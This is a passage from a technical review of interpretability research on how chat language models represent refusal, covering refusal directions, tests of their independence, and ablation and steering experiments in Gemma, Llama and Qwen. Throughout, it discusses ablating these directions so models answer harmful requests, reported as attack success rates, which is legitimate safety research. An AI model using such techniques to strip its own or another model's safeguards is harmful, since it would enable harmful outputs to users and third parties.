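Wollschläger and colleagues also cite work by Park and colleagues that suggests a more basic objection, which is that the ordinary dot product is the wrong way to test whether directions are independent. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the final activation with a vector for that token. Doubling the first coordinate of every final activation and halving the first coordinate of every token vector leaves all the scores unchanged. But it turns the activation directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are orthogonal, into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.6. The model's outputs therefore don't determine which directions are orthogonal. Wollschläger and colleagues add that independent directions were almost orthogonal in Park's experiments, so a right angle may still be a useful hint of independence.

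### Testing an orthogonal pair

Wollschläger and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B by using RDO to train a refusal direction exactly orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction. They then ran the model on 128 harmful instructions and recorded the cosine between the last token's activation and each direction at every layer. Arditi and colleagues had used the same cosine to measure how strongly a prompt expresses the refusal direction, and found it much higher for harmful instructions than for harmless ones in a small Qwen model.

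The team then repeated the run with one direction ablated and tracked the cosine with the other. Ablating the RDO direction lowered the cosine with the difference in means in later layers, and ablating the difference in means lowered the cosine with the RDO direction. If the directions were independent, these cosines would have stayed the same at every layer. In two more models, tested on harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, ablating orthogonal refusal directions also strongly affected the difference-in-means direction.

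Ablating one refusal direction made the cosines fall, so one direction may help to produce the other, or both may depend on some shared process. If the second direction were a backup for the first, ablating the first should have strengthened it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found this kind of compensation when they ablated an attention head, with later components often making up for part of the loss.

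The difference in means might also weaken in late layers because the model is about to give a different reply. Ablating either direction stops many refusals, and the late layers prepare the first word of the reply. The difference in means compares prompts that usually lead to apologies with prompts that usually lead to answers, so any intervention that turns apologies into answers might weaken it there. Researchers could check this by looking only at prompts the model still refuses after the ablation. If the direction that wasn't ablated weakens on those prompts too, the change of reply can't be the reason.

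How independent two directions appear also depends on the layer. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) studies two directions in Gemma 2 9B that are about 75 degrees apart. One separates harmful requests from ordinary questions, and the other separates ordinary questions from questions about the model itself, such as requests for its system prompt. Khindkar and Povarova cite Wollschläger's result and caution that the angle alone does not establish independence.

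To test the directions' effects, they switched off the 250 sparse-autoencoder latents most associated with each one and had a language model grade compliance from 0 to 5. At layer 20, switching off the latents for harmful requests raised compliance with those requests by 0.85 points and compliance with questions about the model by only 0.05. At layer 31, the increases were 0.75 and 0.65. Testing only layer 20 would have suggested that the effect was specific to harmful requests. But the evidence that the directions interact at layer 31 is weak, because each category had only 10 to 20 test prompts and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.65-point increase ran from 0.05 to 1.35.

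### Representational independence

Wollschläger and colleagues responded to the failure of orthogonality by defining a stricter condition. Let x_l be the normal activation at layer l, and let x_l[−v] be the activation at the same layer in a run with v ablated. The directions r and v are representationally independent over a set of layers L if, for every layer l in L,

cos(x_l, r) = cos(x_l[−v], r)

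cos(x_l, v) = cos(x_l[−r], v)

The ablated run removes the direction again after each layer adds its output, so x_l[−v] includes the effects of all earlier ablations. Both equations have to hold, so even a one-way dependence violates the condition.

To find directions that meet it, the team added a fourth loss to RDO. It penalises any change in either cosine:

L(RepInd) = (1/|L|) Σ [(cos(x_l, r) − cos(x_l[−v], r))² + (cos(x_l, v) − cos(x_l[−r], v))²], summed over l in L

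Squaring makes small changes much smaller, so the team gave this loss a weight of 200, compared with 1 for the ablation loss. If one of the two cosines shifted by 0.05 at every layer, the penalty would be 200 × 0.05², or 0.5. Training therefore discourages dependence but doesn't enforce the exact equality in the definition. The refusal losses are still necessary, because a vector the network doesn't use would be independent of every other direction.

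With this loss, the team found a direction in Gemma 2 2B that still mediated refusal but hardly interacted with the difference-in-means direction. Ablating either direction barely changed the other's cosine similarity with the model's activations.

The paper describes the loss in the main text as penalising changes at the last token, but in the appendix as an average over the tokens of the harmful instructions. Suppose that one cosine shifts by 0.2 at every layer, but only at the last token of a 20-token prompt. The weighted penalty would be 8 if the loss covered only that token and 0.4 if it averaged over all 20. Averaging therefore penalises changes much less at the last token, where the model begins its reply, though it also constrains earlier tokens. The published curves for Gemma 2 2B measure the last token directly, so they support independence at that token under either version.

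The loss also skips the last tenth of the layers, because applying it close to the output constrained the model's replies too much. This exception is sensible, since the stream near the output has to represent whether the next word begins an apology or an answer, and any intervention that changes the reply must therefore change the stream too. But training then enforces independence over only about 23 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, and the directions can still interact in the rest.

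Two directions can have exact representational independence and still belong to the same mechanism. In the earlier imaginary model, a single rule adds up two coordinates, yet ablating one axis doesn't change the component along the other. Two separate mechanisms can also fail the test for representational independence, if one is a backup that becomes more active whenever the other is ablated.

### A flaw in using the cosine

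The definition uses cosines instead of dot products, and a cosine also depends on the length of the whole activation. Take x = (3, 4), which has length 5. Its cosine with the second axis is 4/5, or 0.8. Ablating the first axis gives (0, 4), which has length 4, so the cosine rises to 1.0 although the second coordinate is still 4. The two axes therefore fail the test for representational independence, even though orthogonality guarantees that ablating one leaves the component along the other unchanged.

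The cosine can even rise while the component falls. In the earlier example, a layer normally turned (3, 4) into (3, 7), and ablating the first axis left (0, 4). Ablation lowered the second coordinate from 7 to 4 but raised the cosine with the second axis from 0.92 to 1.0.

This distortion is small if v accounts for little of the activation. Let a be the cosine between x and v. Ablating v shortens x by a factor of √(1 − a²), so its cosine with any vector orthogonal to v is multiplied by

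1 / √(1 − a²)

The cosine grows by 25% when a is 0.6, as in the example, by about 2% when a is 0.2, and by about 0.5% when a is 0.1. For instance, x = (1, 4, 8) has length 9 and a cosine of 0.444 with the second axis, and ablating the first axis raises that cosine only to 0.447. In a stream with thousands of dimensions, most directions account for a small part of the activation. The difference-in-means direction may account for more on harmful prompts, since it is the direction along which their average activation differs most from that of harmless prompts.

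Shortening an activation can't by itself explain why the cosines fell in the orthogonality experiment, because it makes them larger. But the cosines could also fall if later layers respond to the ablation by writing more along other directions. If those layers turned (0, 4, 0) into (0, 4, 12), the cosine with the second axis would fall from 1.0 to 0.32 with no change in the second coordinate. Plotting the dot products alongside the cosines would show how much of the drop comes from a change in the component along the measured direction.

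There is also a good argument for using the cosine. Before each attention or MLP block, a normalisation step divides the activation by a number proportional to its length, so the block receives something close to the cosine, apart from learned weights on the coordinates. In the (3, 4) example, the next block would receive a second coordinate 25% larger after the ablation.

Rushing and Nanda measured the effects of this rescaling. In a small model, Pythia 160M, they studied an attention head on the tokens where the head's direct contribution to the correct prediction was largest. Replacing the head's output with zeros reduced the normalisation factor on all of these tokens, which amplified what the other components had written. Across their experiments, they estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of the compensation that follows an ablation. The dot product therefore measures how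 much of a direction the stream contains, while the cosine is closer to what the next block receives, so two directions can be independent by one measure and not by the other.

### How many independent directions are there?

Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for several independent directions in the same model. The first had to be representationally independent of the difference in means, the second of both the difference in means and the first direction, and so on. For each new direction, they summed the independence losses for all the earlier vectors.

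Because results varied between training runs, the team trained five candidates for each direction and kept the one that left the least refusal on validation prompts. They repeated this process five times. Choosing the best of five reduces the risk of mistaking one failed run for evidence that no more directions exist. However, the team selected candidates only by how well they suppressed refusal, so they may have favoured ones that met the independence condition less closely.

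The search found multiple directions with significantly higher success rates than random vectors. This rules out that ablating any vector would work as well, but it is weak evidence that a direction mediates refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, the first independent direction had a success rate of roughly 36%, compared with 79% for the difference in means and 80% for an RDO direction trained without the independence constraint. Requiring independence from just one other direction therefore greatly reduced control over refusal.

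Ablating the first direction made the model answer some harmful requests, even though the component along the difference in means, as measured by the cosine, stayed near its normal level. A normal component along that direction is therefore not always enough to make the model refuse. This is evidence against the view that the difference in means alone determines whether the model refuses, but a single rule that adds the two components would give the same result.

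Success rates declined with each added direction. Wollschläger and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that each new direction has to satisfy more constraints, which makes the optimisation harder. The other is that the models contain only a limited number of directions that contribute independently to refusal.

The loss function would produce some decline even if the supply of independent directions were unlimited. Because the independence losses are summed, not averaged, the same dependence on each earlier vector adds five times as much to the loss for the fifth direction as for the first. A shift of 0.05 in one cosine per pair would add 0.5 for the first direction and 2.5 for the fifth, while the weights on the refusal losses stay the same. Training therefore prioritizes independence over control of refusal more with each added direction.

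A control could help separate the two explanations. Researchers could train a new direction to be independent of the difference in means and of four directions that the model uses for information unrelated to refusal, such as the language or topic of the prompt. This would match the number of constraints on the fifth direction, but the four unrelated directions would not rule out any refusal directions. If the success rate fell as far, the difficulty of the optimisation alone could explain the decline. If it stayed close to that of the first independent direction, the model would probably have few independent refusal directions beyond those already found.

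Wollschläger and colleagues conclude from these independent directions that "multiple *independent* mechanisms" mediate refusal. To support this conclusion, they also ablated several of the directions together and tested whether changing the prompt could suppress one of them.

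## What would show that two directions are separate mechanisms?

Wollschläger and colleagues treat directions that pass their independence test as separate mechanisms, but whether they are right depends on what "separate" means. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) start from the principle in causality research that mechanisms are independent if changing one neither alters the others nor gives any information about them. If two refusal mechanisms were independent in this sense, each would keep following the same rule however researchers changed the other.

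Researchers can't directly observe whether two directions are separate mechanisms. They have to infer it from the angle between the directions, how an intervention along one changes activations along the other, or how interventions along each change the model's replies. With any of these methods, they can mistake one mechanism for two, or two for one.

### Right angles

The ordinary angle between two directions doesn't reliably show whether they are separate mechanisms. Orthogonal directions such as (1, 1) and (1, −1) can have the same effect, and directions that aren't orthogonal can affect different mechanisms. For example, suppose one mechanism reads the first coordinate of an activation, another reads the second, and nothing reads the third. The directions (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) have a cosine of 0.5, but adding or ablating the first direction affects only the first mechanism, and doing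 so with the second affects only the second.

Miller and colleagues argue that almost-orthogonal features still make isolated interventions easier. Let each feature have a unit direction f, and let the model read the feature by taking the dot product of the activation with f. Raising feature j by δ then also shifts the reading of feature k by δ(f_j · f_k), and the total interference is

δ² Σ (f_j · f_k)², summed over all other features k

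If two feature directions have a cosine of 0.3, raising one feature by 10 units shifts the reading of the other by 3. Many small overlaps can also add up. A thousand features at a cosine of 0.03 add ten times as much to the sum of squared cosines as one feature at 0.3. Miller and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far the model's output can depart from that of a perfectly isolated intervention. The bound depends on this interference and on an error that exists before the intervention.

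To test this idea, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with a penalty on overlapping features, inserted it halfway through Gemma 2 2B, and fine-tuned the model around it on mathematics problems. In a problem about a man called Mike, they replaced the feature for his name with one for the prefix "aqua". The model wrote about Aquaman instead and still reached the right answer. They report that the penalty made such swaps more isolated without reducing accuracy.

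This is a good reason to build models with nearly orthogonal features, but it doesn't make orthogonality a test of whether two directions are separate mechanisms. The proof assumes that the model reads each feature along its own direction and that nothing afterwards mixes the readings. In the experiment, the model had also adapted to the new features. None of these conditions has to hold for two refusal directions in an ordinary chat model.

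### Angles that depend on the vocabulary

Rescaling a model's activations and token vectors can change the angle between two directions without changing any output. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) therefore replaces the dot product with a "causal inner product", under which any two concepts that can vary independently are orthogonal. Language and gender are two such concepts, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of English or French with male or female.

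Let γ be the vector that the model uses to score a token, and Cov(γ) the covariance matrix of these vectors over the whole vocabulary. For differences between token vectors, a and b, Park and colleagues use

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

Their conversion between token vectors and activations gives the matching formula for two directions u and v in the final activation:

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ) v

Adding u to the final activation changes each token's score by u · γ. The second formula is therefore the covariance between the score changes from u and those from v. It is zero if v is equally likely to raise a token's score whether or not u does.

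The formula gives the same result before and after the rescaling in the earlier example, which turned the orthogonal directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (2, 1) and (2, −1). The rescaling halved the token vectors' first coordinates, which cut the variance of those coordinates to a quarter. If the two coordinates were uncorrelated and each originally had a variance of 1, the causal inner product is 0 before the change and 2 × ¼ × 2 − 1 × 1 = 0 after it.

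Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in Llama 2 7B. Most pairs were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product, and the exceptions were mainly pairs of related concepts, such as different verb forms. The ordinary dot product also worked fairly well in Llama 2, but in Gemma 2B only the causal inner product reflected the concepts' meanings. Orthogonality under the ordinary dot product may therefore be a useful hint that two directions represent unrelated concepts in some models but not in others.

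The causal inner product is hard to apply to refusal. Park and colleagues define concepts by pairs of single tokens, such as "king" and "queen". *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no such pairs, and refusal has the same problem, since "I" can begin an apology or an answer. Park and colleagues also leave intermediate layers, where refusal directions act, to future work. Their formula is also partly a choice, because their conditions leave as many free parameters as the residual stream has dimensions.

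The measure can also miss separate mechanisms or wrongly indicate them. If two separate mechanisms both led to "I'm sorry", their directions near the output would favour the same tokens, so they would not be orthogonal. Two directions in a middle layer might favour unrelated tokens, and so count as orthogonal, but feed the same later component.

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues give a more general warning. They applied the same rescaling to words for joy and sadness, which should point in roughly opposite directions, and found them nearly orthogonal. They got similar results with made-up categories of unrelated words, and with random token vectors in place of trained ones. They explain that the rescaling pushes token vectors towards right angles, and that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal anyway.

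Researchers should therefore expect a cosine near zero by default, so *When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the pairs of concepts that deviate from orthogonality. Right angles are even less informative about refusal cones and Wollschläger's orthogonal pair, because the training procedure imposed them.

### Late readouts and backups

Representational independence is a better criterion because it accounts for the effects of an ablation across layers. But two directions can stay independent through most of the network and then feed into the same readout in a late layer.

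*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a readout of this kind. The study used a sparse autoencoder to break a small model's refusal direction into features. Only one of these features wrote the opening word of the refusal, and that feature accounted for the causal effect. The study compared refusals with wrong answers, not harmful requests with harmless ones, so the result may not apply to how chat models refuse harmful requests. If it does, directions for the other features could be independent of each other and still depend on the same last step. Wollschläger's training loss would probably miss this dependence because it skips the last tenth of the layers.

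The opposite error occurs with backups. A backup is like the second of two heaters in a room, each with its own thermostat. Switching off the first heater cools the room, so the second runs harder, even though its thermostat works the same way as before.

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) found possible backups in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. They collected the sparse-autoencoder latents closest to each model's refusal direction and discarded those with little effect on the probability of "I" as the first word. Ablating the remaining latents made Llama answer about 70% of 861 harmful prompts and Gemma about 33%.

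Of these latents, 77 of 110 in Llama and 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma were inactive on the prompts for which they seemed to matter. Leaving the inactive latents out of the ablation reduced the number of prompts answered from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma, even though ablating an inactive latent should do nothing. Prakash and colleagues conclude that ablating the active latents had activated the inactive ones, which they call "hydra" features after the monster that grows new heads.

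The Llama latents may not be backups for refusal. About 74% of them switched on at fixed tokens of the chat template, and nearly all of those at the marker that opens the text. A token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, so at the opening marker they are the same for every request, and latents that switch on there can't be detecting harm. Their activity may instead be a side effect of ablating the other latents at a token that later tokens rely on.

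The evidence is better in Gemma, where the silent latents fired on a wider range of tokens. Forcing them to be active on harmless requests made Gemma warn that meditation was harmful and, at higher strengths, refuse to discuss it. Llama did not clearly refuse in the same test.

Wollschläger's search is unlikely to find a backup even if one exists. Its independence loss penalises a rise in a cosine as much as a fall, although only a rise suggests a backup. The ablation loss also makes a backup hard to find, because ablating a dormant backup changes nothing while the main mechanism works. If the backup is complete, ablating only the main mechanism doesn't stop refusals either, so neither direction would pass the ablation test alone. In many models, ablating the difference in means stops most refusals, so any backup for those requests must be weak, but finding one would still require ablating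 both directions together.

### Ablating several directions together

Joint ablation tests whether removing another direction further affects refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues ablated their representationally independent directions together in Gemma 2 2B. The attack success rate rose with each direction added. With four, it exceeded the rate from ablating the difference-in-means direction, and returns diminished after that. They take this as evidence that the directions capture different aspects of refusal and are not "different manifestations of a single mechanism".

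A single mechanism could produce the same curve. Suppose the model refuses whenever the signal along one direction g is above 1, and harmful requests have signals spread evenly between 1 and 1.8. Ablating several orthogonal directions removes a share of the signal equal to the sum of their squared cosines with g. Let this share be 40% for the difference in means and 12% for each of five independent directions, for a total of 100%, the maximum for orthogonal directions. The table shows calculated results, not measurements from a model.

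| Directions ablated | Signal left | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 60% | 83% |
| 1 independent direction | 88% | 17% |
| 2 independent directions | 76% | 39% |
| 3 independent directions | 64% | 70% |
| 4 independent directions | 52% | 100% |
| 5 independent directions | 40% | 100% |

The success rate rises as directions are added, passes that of the difference in means at four directions, and then levels off, even though there is only one mechanism. The example requires every request to be fairly close to the threshold, though amplification across layers would relax this.

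As a control for this kind of explanation, Wollschläger and colleagues ablated several difference-in-means directions from different layers and found no improvement over ablating one. Ablating an additional refusal direction therefore does not always raise the success rate. But the difference-in-means directions all come from the same subtraction, so they may overlap heavily. In the example, a second direction that overlaps heavily with the first would remove little more of the signal along g, and so would add little to the success rate.

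Orthogonal refusal directions trained without the independence loss would make a better control. If ablating four of them together worked as well as ablating four independent ones, independence would not explain the gain.

The average success rate also doesn't show which requests the model answers. In the example, ablating any one of the five directions makes the model answer the same 17% of requests, those with the weakest signals. Ablating two makes it answer 39%, including some that it refuses when either is ablated alone. If the two directions instead belonged to mechanisms for different requests, ablating each would make the model answer a different set, and ablating both would make it answer only the requests in those two sets. Comparing replies request by request could therefore distinguish the two explanations even when the averages are similar.

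### Can prompts move the direction?

In another test, Wollschläger and colleagues used optimised inputs to lower the expression of their first independent direction, and the model answered 36% of the harmful requests. Inputs can therefore affect this direction, which counts against the worry that it works only through a normally dormant pathway. But the optimisation also directly rewarded compliance, so the 36% may not be due to this direction alone. The test would be evidence of a separate mechanism only if it also showed that the inputs left the expression of the difference-in-means direction unchanged.

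### Does the order of interventions matter?

If two directions act on separate mechanisms, one might expect the order of the interventions not to matter. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, tested this with two directions for moral judgement in Qwen 2.5 7B. One distinguishes questions about rules from questions about consequences, and the other distinguishes permissive from prohibitive judgements. Shi added one direction at layer 5 and the other at layer 10, then swapped their layers and measured how much this changed the model's log-odds of calling an action acceptable.

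The average change was 0.719, compared with 0.915 for 100 pairs of random directions. Shi reports a p-value below 0.0001 and interprets the difference as a sign of independent pathways, but the difference is weak evidence that the moral pair is unusual. The random pairs had a standard deviation of 0.134, so the moral pair was about 1.5 standard deviations below their mean, and about 8 of the 100 random pairs depended even less on order.

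A more basic problem is that a single mechanism can also pass the test perfectly. If later layers respond in proportion to the component along one direction g, and the response is the same at both layers, the two contributions add up to the same total in either order.

Two separate mechanisms can also fail a test that requires the same result whichever direction is added first. Suppose that adding direction A changes the log-odds by 2 at layer 5 and by 1 at layer 10, while adding B changes them by 1 at either layer. Adding A at layer 5 and B at layer 10 gives a total change of 3, while the reverse order gives 2, although neither direction affects the other. Getting the same result in either order is compatible with separate mechanisms but is weak evidence for them.

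### Double dissociation

A double dissociation occurs when each of two interventions changes a behaviour that the other does not change. A single dissociation is weaker evidence of separate mechanisms, because one behaviour may be harder to disrupt. If ablating a direction stopped refusals of requests about fraud but not about violence, the model might have separate mechanisms for the two, or its refusals about violence might depend on a stronger signal through the same mechanism. If ablating a second direction had the reverse effect, a difference in strength could not explain both results.

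Shi reports a double dissociation between the two moral directions. In Qwen, activations along one direction had a correlation of 0.90 with the type of question and 0.03 with the judgement. For the other direction, the correlations were 0.02 and 0.86. Results were similar in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. These correlations show that the directions carry different information, but not that they control different behaviours. Adding either direction changed the same output, the log-odds of calling an action acceptable, and ablating them had almost no selective effect. Shi therefore claims only that the directions are sufficient to change judgements, not that the model needs them.

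Joad and colleagues found part of a double dissociation for refusal. When they ablated a direction for safety refusals, those refusals almost disappeared, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were too vague, were beyond their abilities or treated them as human. On its own, this might mean only that the remaining refusals are harder to suppress. Their addition results also count against separate mechanisms, because adding any of their directions raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in nearly the same proportions.

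Even a complete double dissociation would not prove that two directions have separate paths all the way to refusal. A model might have one detector for fraud and another for violence, both feeding a single decision to refuse. Ablating either detector would then stop only the refusals that depend on it. Conversely, a main mechanism and a separate backup that covered exactly the same requests would never produce a double dissociation, because no request would depend on just one of them.

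### Which combination would be convincing?

No single test can identify every arrangement, but several tests together could. The table compares the expected results for two directions in four simplified cases.

| Test | One shared readout | Two detectors, one decision | Main mechanism and complete backup | Two complete mechanisms for different requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does ablating one change activity along the other? | Not necessarily | No | Yes, the backup becomes more active | No |
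| Which requests does the model answer after ablating either one? | Largely the same ones | A different kind for each | Almost none | A different kind for each |
| Which does it answer after ablating both? | Also some that neither ablation affects alone | Both kinds | Most | Both kinds |
| Does a later direction control all the refusals? | Yes | Yes | Only close to the output | Only close to the output |

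Only the last test can distinguish two complete mechanisms from two detectors that feed a shared one, so researchers would have to look for a later direction whose ablation stops both kinds of refusal. They will almost always find one close to the output, since most refusals begin with the same few words. A claim of separate mechanisms should therefore specify the layer up to which they stay separate. Arditi et al. ignored the last fifth of the layers for a similar reason, and the same limit would be sensible here.

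The most convincing evidence for two mechanisms would be a double dissociation on new requests, under both ablation and addition, with no shared direction controlling both in the first four fifths of the layers. To establish that one direction is a backup for the other, researchers would need to show that ablating both stops refusals that neither ablation stops alone, and that the backup becomes active at tokens after the request, where it could respond to harm.

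Wollschläger and colleagues tested joint ablation and activity across layers in Gemma 2 2B, and reported success rates for the benchmark as a whole. The next step would be to compare which requests the model answers after each ablation, which would require only the replies that such experiments already produce.

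## Do different kinds of refusal use different directions?

A chat model may decline a request because the request is harmful or too vague, because the model lacks the ability or knowledge to fulfil it, or because someone has told the model to refuse. The main single-direction and cone experiments used harmful requests, so they don't show whether the same directions mediate other kinds of refusal. Joad and colleagues tested this on the widest range of refusals, using Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B Chat.

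### Eleven sets of prompts

Joad and colleagues assembled 11 sets of prompts from four existing collections. Six sets concern safety. Two of these are general, and the others cover hate speech, crimes, inappropriate topics and unqualified professional advice. Another four sets contain requests that no model could properly fulfil, because they assume the model is human, ask for something beyond its abilities (such as transcribing audio), leave out necessary information, or have no determinate answer. The last set comes from XSTest and is supposed to represent over-refusal. For each set, the team subtracted the average activation on 32 harmless prompts from the average on 32 prompts that a model should decline.

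The over-refusal label is misleading. According to the paper's appendix, the prompts that the model should decline in that set are XSTest's unsafe prompts, not harmless ones that a model wrongly refused, so the resulting direction is a seventh safety direction.

The directions differ considerably. In Gemma, the average cosine is 0.71 for pairs of safety directions, 0.64 for pairs among the other four, and 0.42 for pairs with one direction from each group. Individual pairs range from 0.92 (hate speech and crimes) to −0.06 (XSTest and incomplete requests). Sampling noise can't explain these differences, because directions computed from different samples of the same category have average cosines above 0.95. Subject matter alone probably doesn't explain them either, since every set covers many topics.

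However, the typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 are weaker evidence of a shared refusal component than they seem. All the sets except XSTest draw their harmless prompts from the same pool. Let u₁ and u₂ be the average activations for two kinds of refusal, and b the average for the harmless prompts, all measured from a common centre. If the three vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, then

cos(u₁ − b, u₂ − b) = (b · b) / (√2 × √2) = 0.5

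Two unrelated categories would therefore have a cosine of 0.5 just because both subtract the same b. XSTest has its own harmless prompts, and its cosines with the four non-safety directions are indeed low, at −0.06 to 0.24. But the cosines for one general safety set that uses the shared pool are only slightly higher, at 0.13 to 0.31, so the shared prompts are probably not the whole explanation.

### One control knob?

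Joad and colleagues added each direction to the activations on 200 test prompts, half harmful and half harmless. They conclude that the directions act as a "shared one-dimensional control knob", meaning that adding any of them makes the model refuse more prompts of both kinds, and the choice of direction mainly affects how it refuses.

At the steering strengths used for the paper's main results, the models refused at least 90% of harmless prompts in 30 of the 33 combinations of model and direction. This agreement is weak evidence that the directions act as a single control, because directions with quite different effects would look the same once each was strong enough to make a model refuse almost everything.

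The appendix gives results for weaker additions. The table shows the percentage of prompts refused at a strength of 1 in Llama (2.5 in the main results) and 30 in Gemma (100 in the main results).

| Direction added | Llama, harmful | Llama, harmless | Gemma, harmful | Gemma, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General safety (WildGuard) | 58 | 31 | 97 | 59 |
| General safety (CoCoNot) | 57 | 32 | 99 | 56 |
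| Hate speech | 56 | 33 | 98 | 65 |
| Crimes | 60 | 31 | 98 | 66 |
| Inappropriate topics | 60 | 30 | 99 | 60 |
| Unqualified advice | 58 | 31 | 98 | 82 |
| XSTest | 57 | 31 | 95 | 65 |
| Treats the model as human | 55 | 31 | 95 | 38 |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 52 | 31 | 91 | 38 |
| No determinate answer | 49 | 34 | 96 | 40 |
| Incomplete | 46 | 30 | 92 | 38 |

Some directions need a larger steering coefficient α than others, but this can happen even if only one direction g matters, because a vector less aligned with g needs a larger α to have the same effect. A better test is to compare directions at strengths that cause the same amount of over-refusal. If only g matters, they should also cause the same number of refusals of harmful requests.

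In Llama, the directions for inappropriate topics and incomplete requests both raise refusals of harmless prompts from 26% to 30%. But the inappropriate-topics direction raises refusals of harmful prompts from 44% to 60%, while the incomplete-requests direction raises them only to 46%. The safety directions are more selective, as one would expect if they amplified a signal that harmful requests already produce. In Gemma, refusals of harmful prompts are too close to 100% for a good comparison.

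Gemma's refusal rate without steering is also uncertain. Joad and colleagues put it at 50% for both harmful and harmless prompts, because they chose equal numbers that the model had refused and answered. That figure is probably wrong, since Llama should also have started at 50% but its measured rates without steering were 44% and 26%. If the figure is right, adding any of the directions at a strength of 10 cut Gemma's refusals of harmless prompts to between 20% and 29% but raised its refusals of harmful ones to about 95%, whereas a single control for refusal would move both rates the same way.

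According to the paper's appendix, the curves "remain distinguishable at moderate strength" and converge to near-identical behaviour at high strength. In Qwen, the direction for incomplete requests is an exception even at high strength. With it added, the model refused only about half of the prompts of each kind and answered 60% of a sample of harmful requests that it normally refused.

The differences in style are clearest in Gemma. A language model sorted the refusals of 25 harmful requests by the reason given. With either the direction for requests beyond Gemma's abilities or the one for requests that treat it as human, the reason was always Gemma's limitations. With the direction for incomplete requests, the reason was an unclear request in 76% of refusals. With most of the safety directions, it was safety or ethics in at least 88%. The pattern is weaker in the other two models. In Llama,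 for example, the direction for requests that treat it as human most often produced safety refusals.

Joad and colleagues tested whether these reasons just follow the topic of the prompts. They rewrote the prompts used to compute a direction, keeping the subject but inviting a different kind of refusal. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, the new direction increased refusals of that type from 6 to 26 out of 50. Four of the six rewritings shifted the reasons as intended, three of them only slightly.

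The differences in style also suggest that two separate mechanisms could produce the similar refusal rates. Adding the direction for incomplete requests may make a model treat every request as incomplete, while adding a safety direction makes it treat every request as harmful. The classifier counts both "I don't understand" and "that would be illegal" as refusals. Researchers could test this explanation by adding the direction for incomplete requests while ablating the safety direction. If the model still refused, the added direction would not need the safety direction to work.

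### Removing the directions

Ablation results are less uniform. The first 12 rows of the table show the main results, as the percentage of normally refused requests that the models stopped refusing, pooled across all 11 kinds of request. The last two rows come from the appendix.

| Direction ablated | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety (WildGuard) | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| General safety (CoCoNot) | 59.5 | 32.0 | 0.4 |
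| Hate speech | 6.5 | 19.1 | 0.4 |
| Crimes | 48.3 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| Inappropriate topics | 2.2 | 16.0 | 1.3 |
| Unqualified advice | 8.2 | 19.5 | 0.0 |
| XSTest | 73.5 | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| Treats the model as human | 1.3 | 19.5 | 0.4 |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 0.9 | 14.5 | 3.1 |
| No determinate answer | 2.6 | 22.3 | 1.3 |
| Incomplete | 1.3 | 17.6 | 0.0 |
| Mixed direction, as reported | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |
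| Mixed in equal parts, average of five samples | 35.0 | 37.9 | 45.8 |
| WildGuard only, different selection of prompts | 87.1 | 60.5 | 75.8 |

Joad and colleagues describe the mixed direction as computed from a blend of prompts from all 11 sets, and infer from its success that the different refusals share a common core. But in the appendix, the same figures belong to other directions. Qwen's 87.1% is for a direction computed only from WildGuard prompts. The figures for Llama and Gemma are the best of five samples under a method that filters the prompts as well as mixing them. Directions that blend the sets in equal parts do much worse on average, and their success varies widely between samples. In Qwen, the best of five removed 63.8% of refusals.

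The WildGuard-only direction comes from the same collection as the first direction in the table and uses the same number of prompts, yet in Gemma it removed 75.8% of refusals, compared with 1.8% for the first direction. The low figures therefore can't show that a single kind of refusal is too narrow a source for a general refusal direction. The team selected the prompts for the two WildGuard directions differently, but this hardly explains such a large gap, since random samples of WildGuard prompts give almost identical directions in Gemma.

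Ablation may have affected Llama even less than its low scores suggest. According to the appendix, Llama's test used 256 requests that a Qwen model refused, but the appendix elsewhere gives 203 as the number that Llama itself refused. If the 203 are part of the 256, Llama already answered a fifth of the requests before any ablation, and its scores of 14% to 20% might reflect no effect at all.

In the earlier experiment where ablating one safety direction removed nearly all safety refusals, Gemma still refused 0% to 15% of requests in each safety set and 34% to 45% in each of the other four sets. Qwen's results were similar, except that it refused only 15% of incomplete requests. Llama fits the pattern less well, because it still refused 43% of one safety set and only 11% of incomplete requests. The paper also reports that over-refusal fell almost to zero, but this is uninformative because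 the team had chosen harmless prompts that Gemma already answered.

Safety refusals and other refusals partly share a mechanism, and the amount they share varies between models. The WildGuard-only direction removed 92% of safety refusals and 76% of other refusals in Qwen, compared with 96% and 25% in Gemma.

These results don't show a double dissociation. In Gemma, ablating any of the four non-safety directions removed less than 5% of non-safety refusals. The directions can produce refusals in a particular style, but the model can still refuse without them, so they don't appear to fully mediate even their own kind of refusal.

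### A core and a tail of latents

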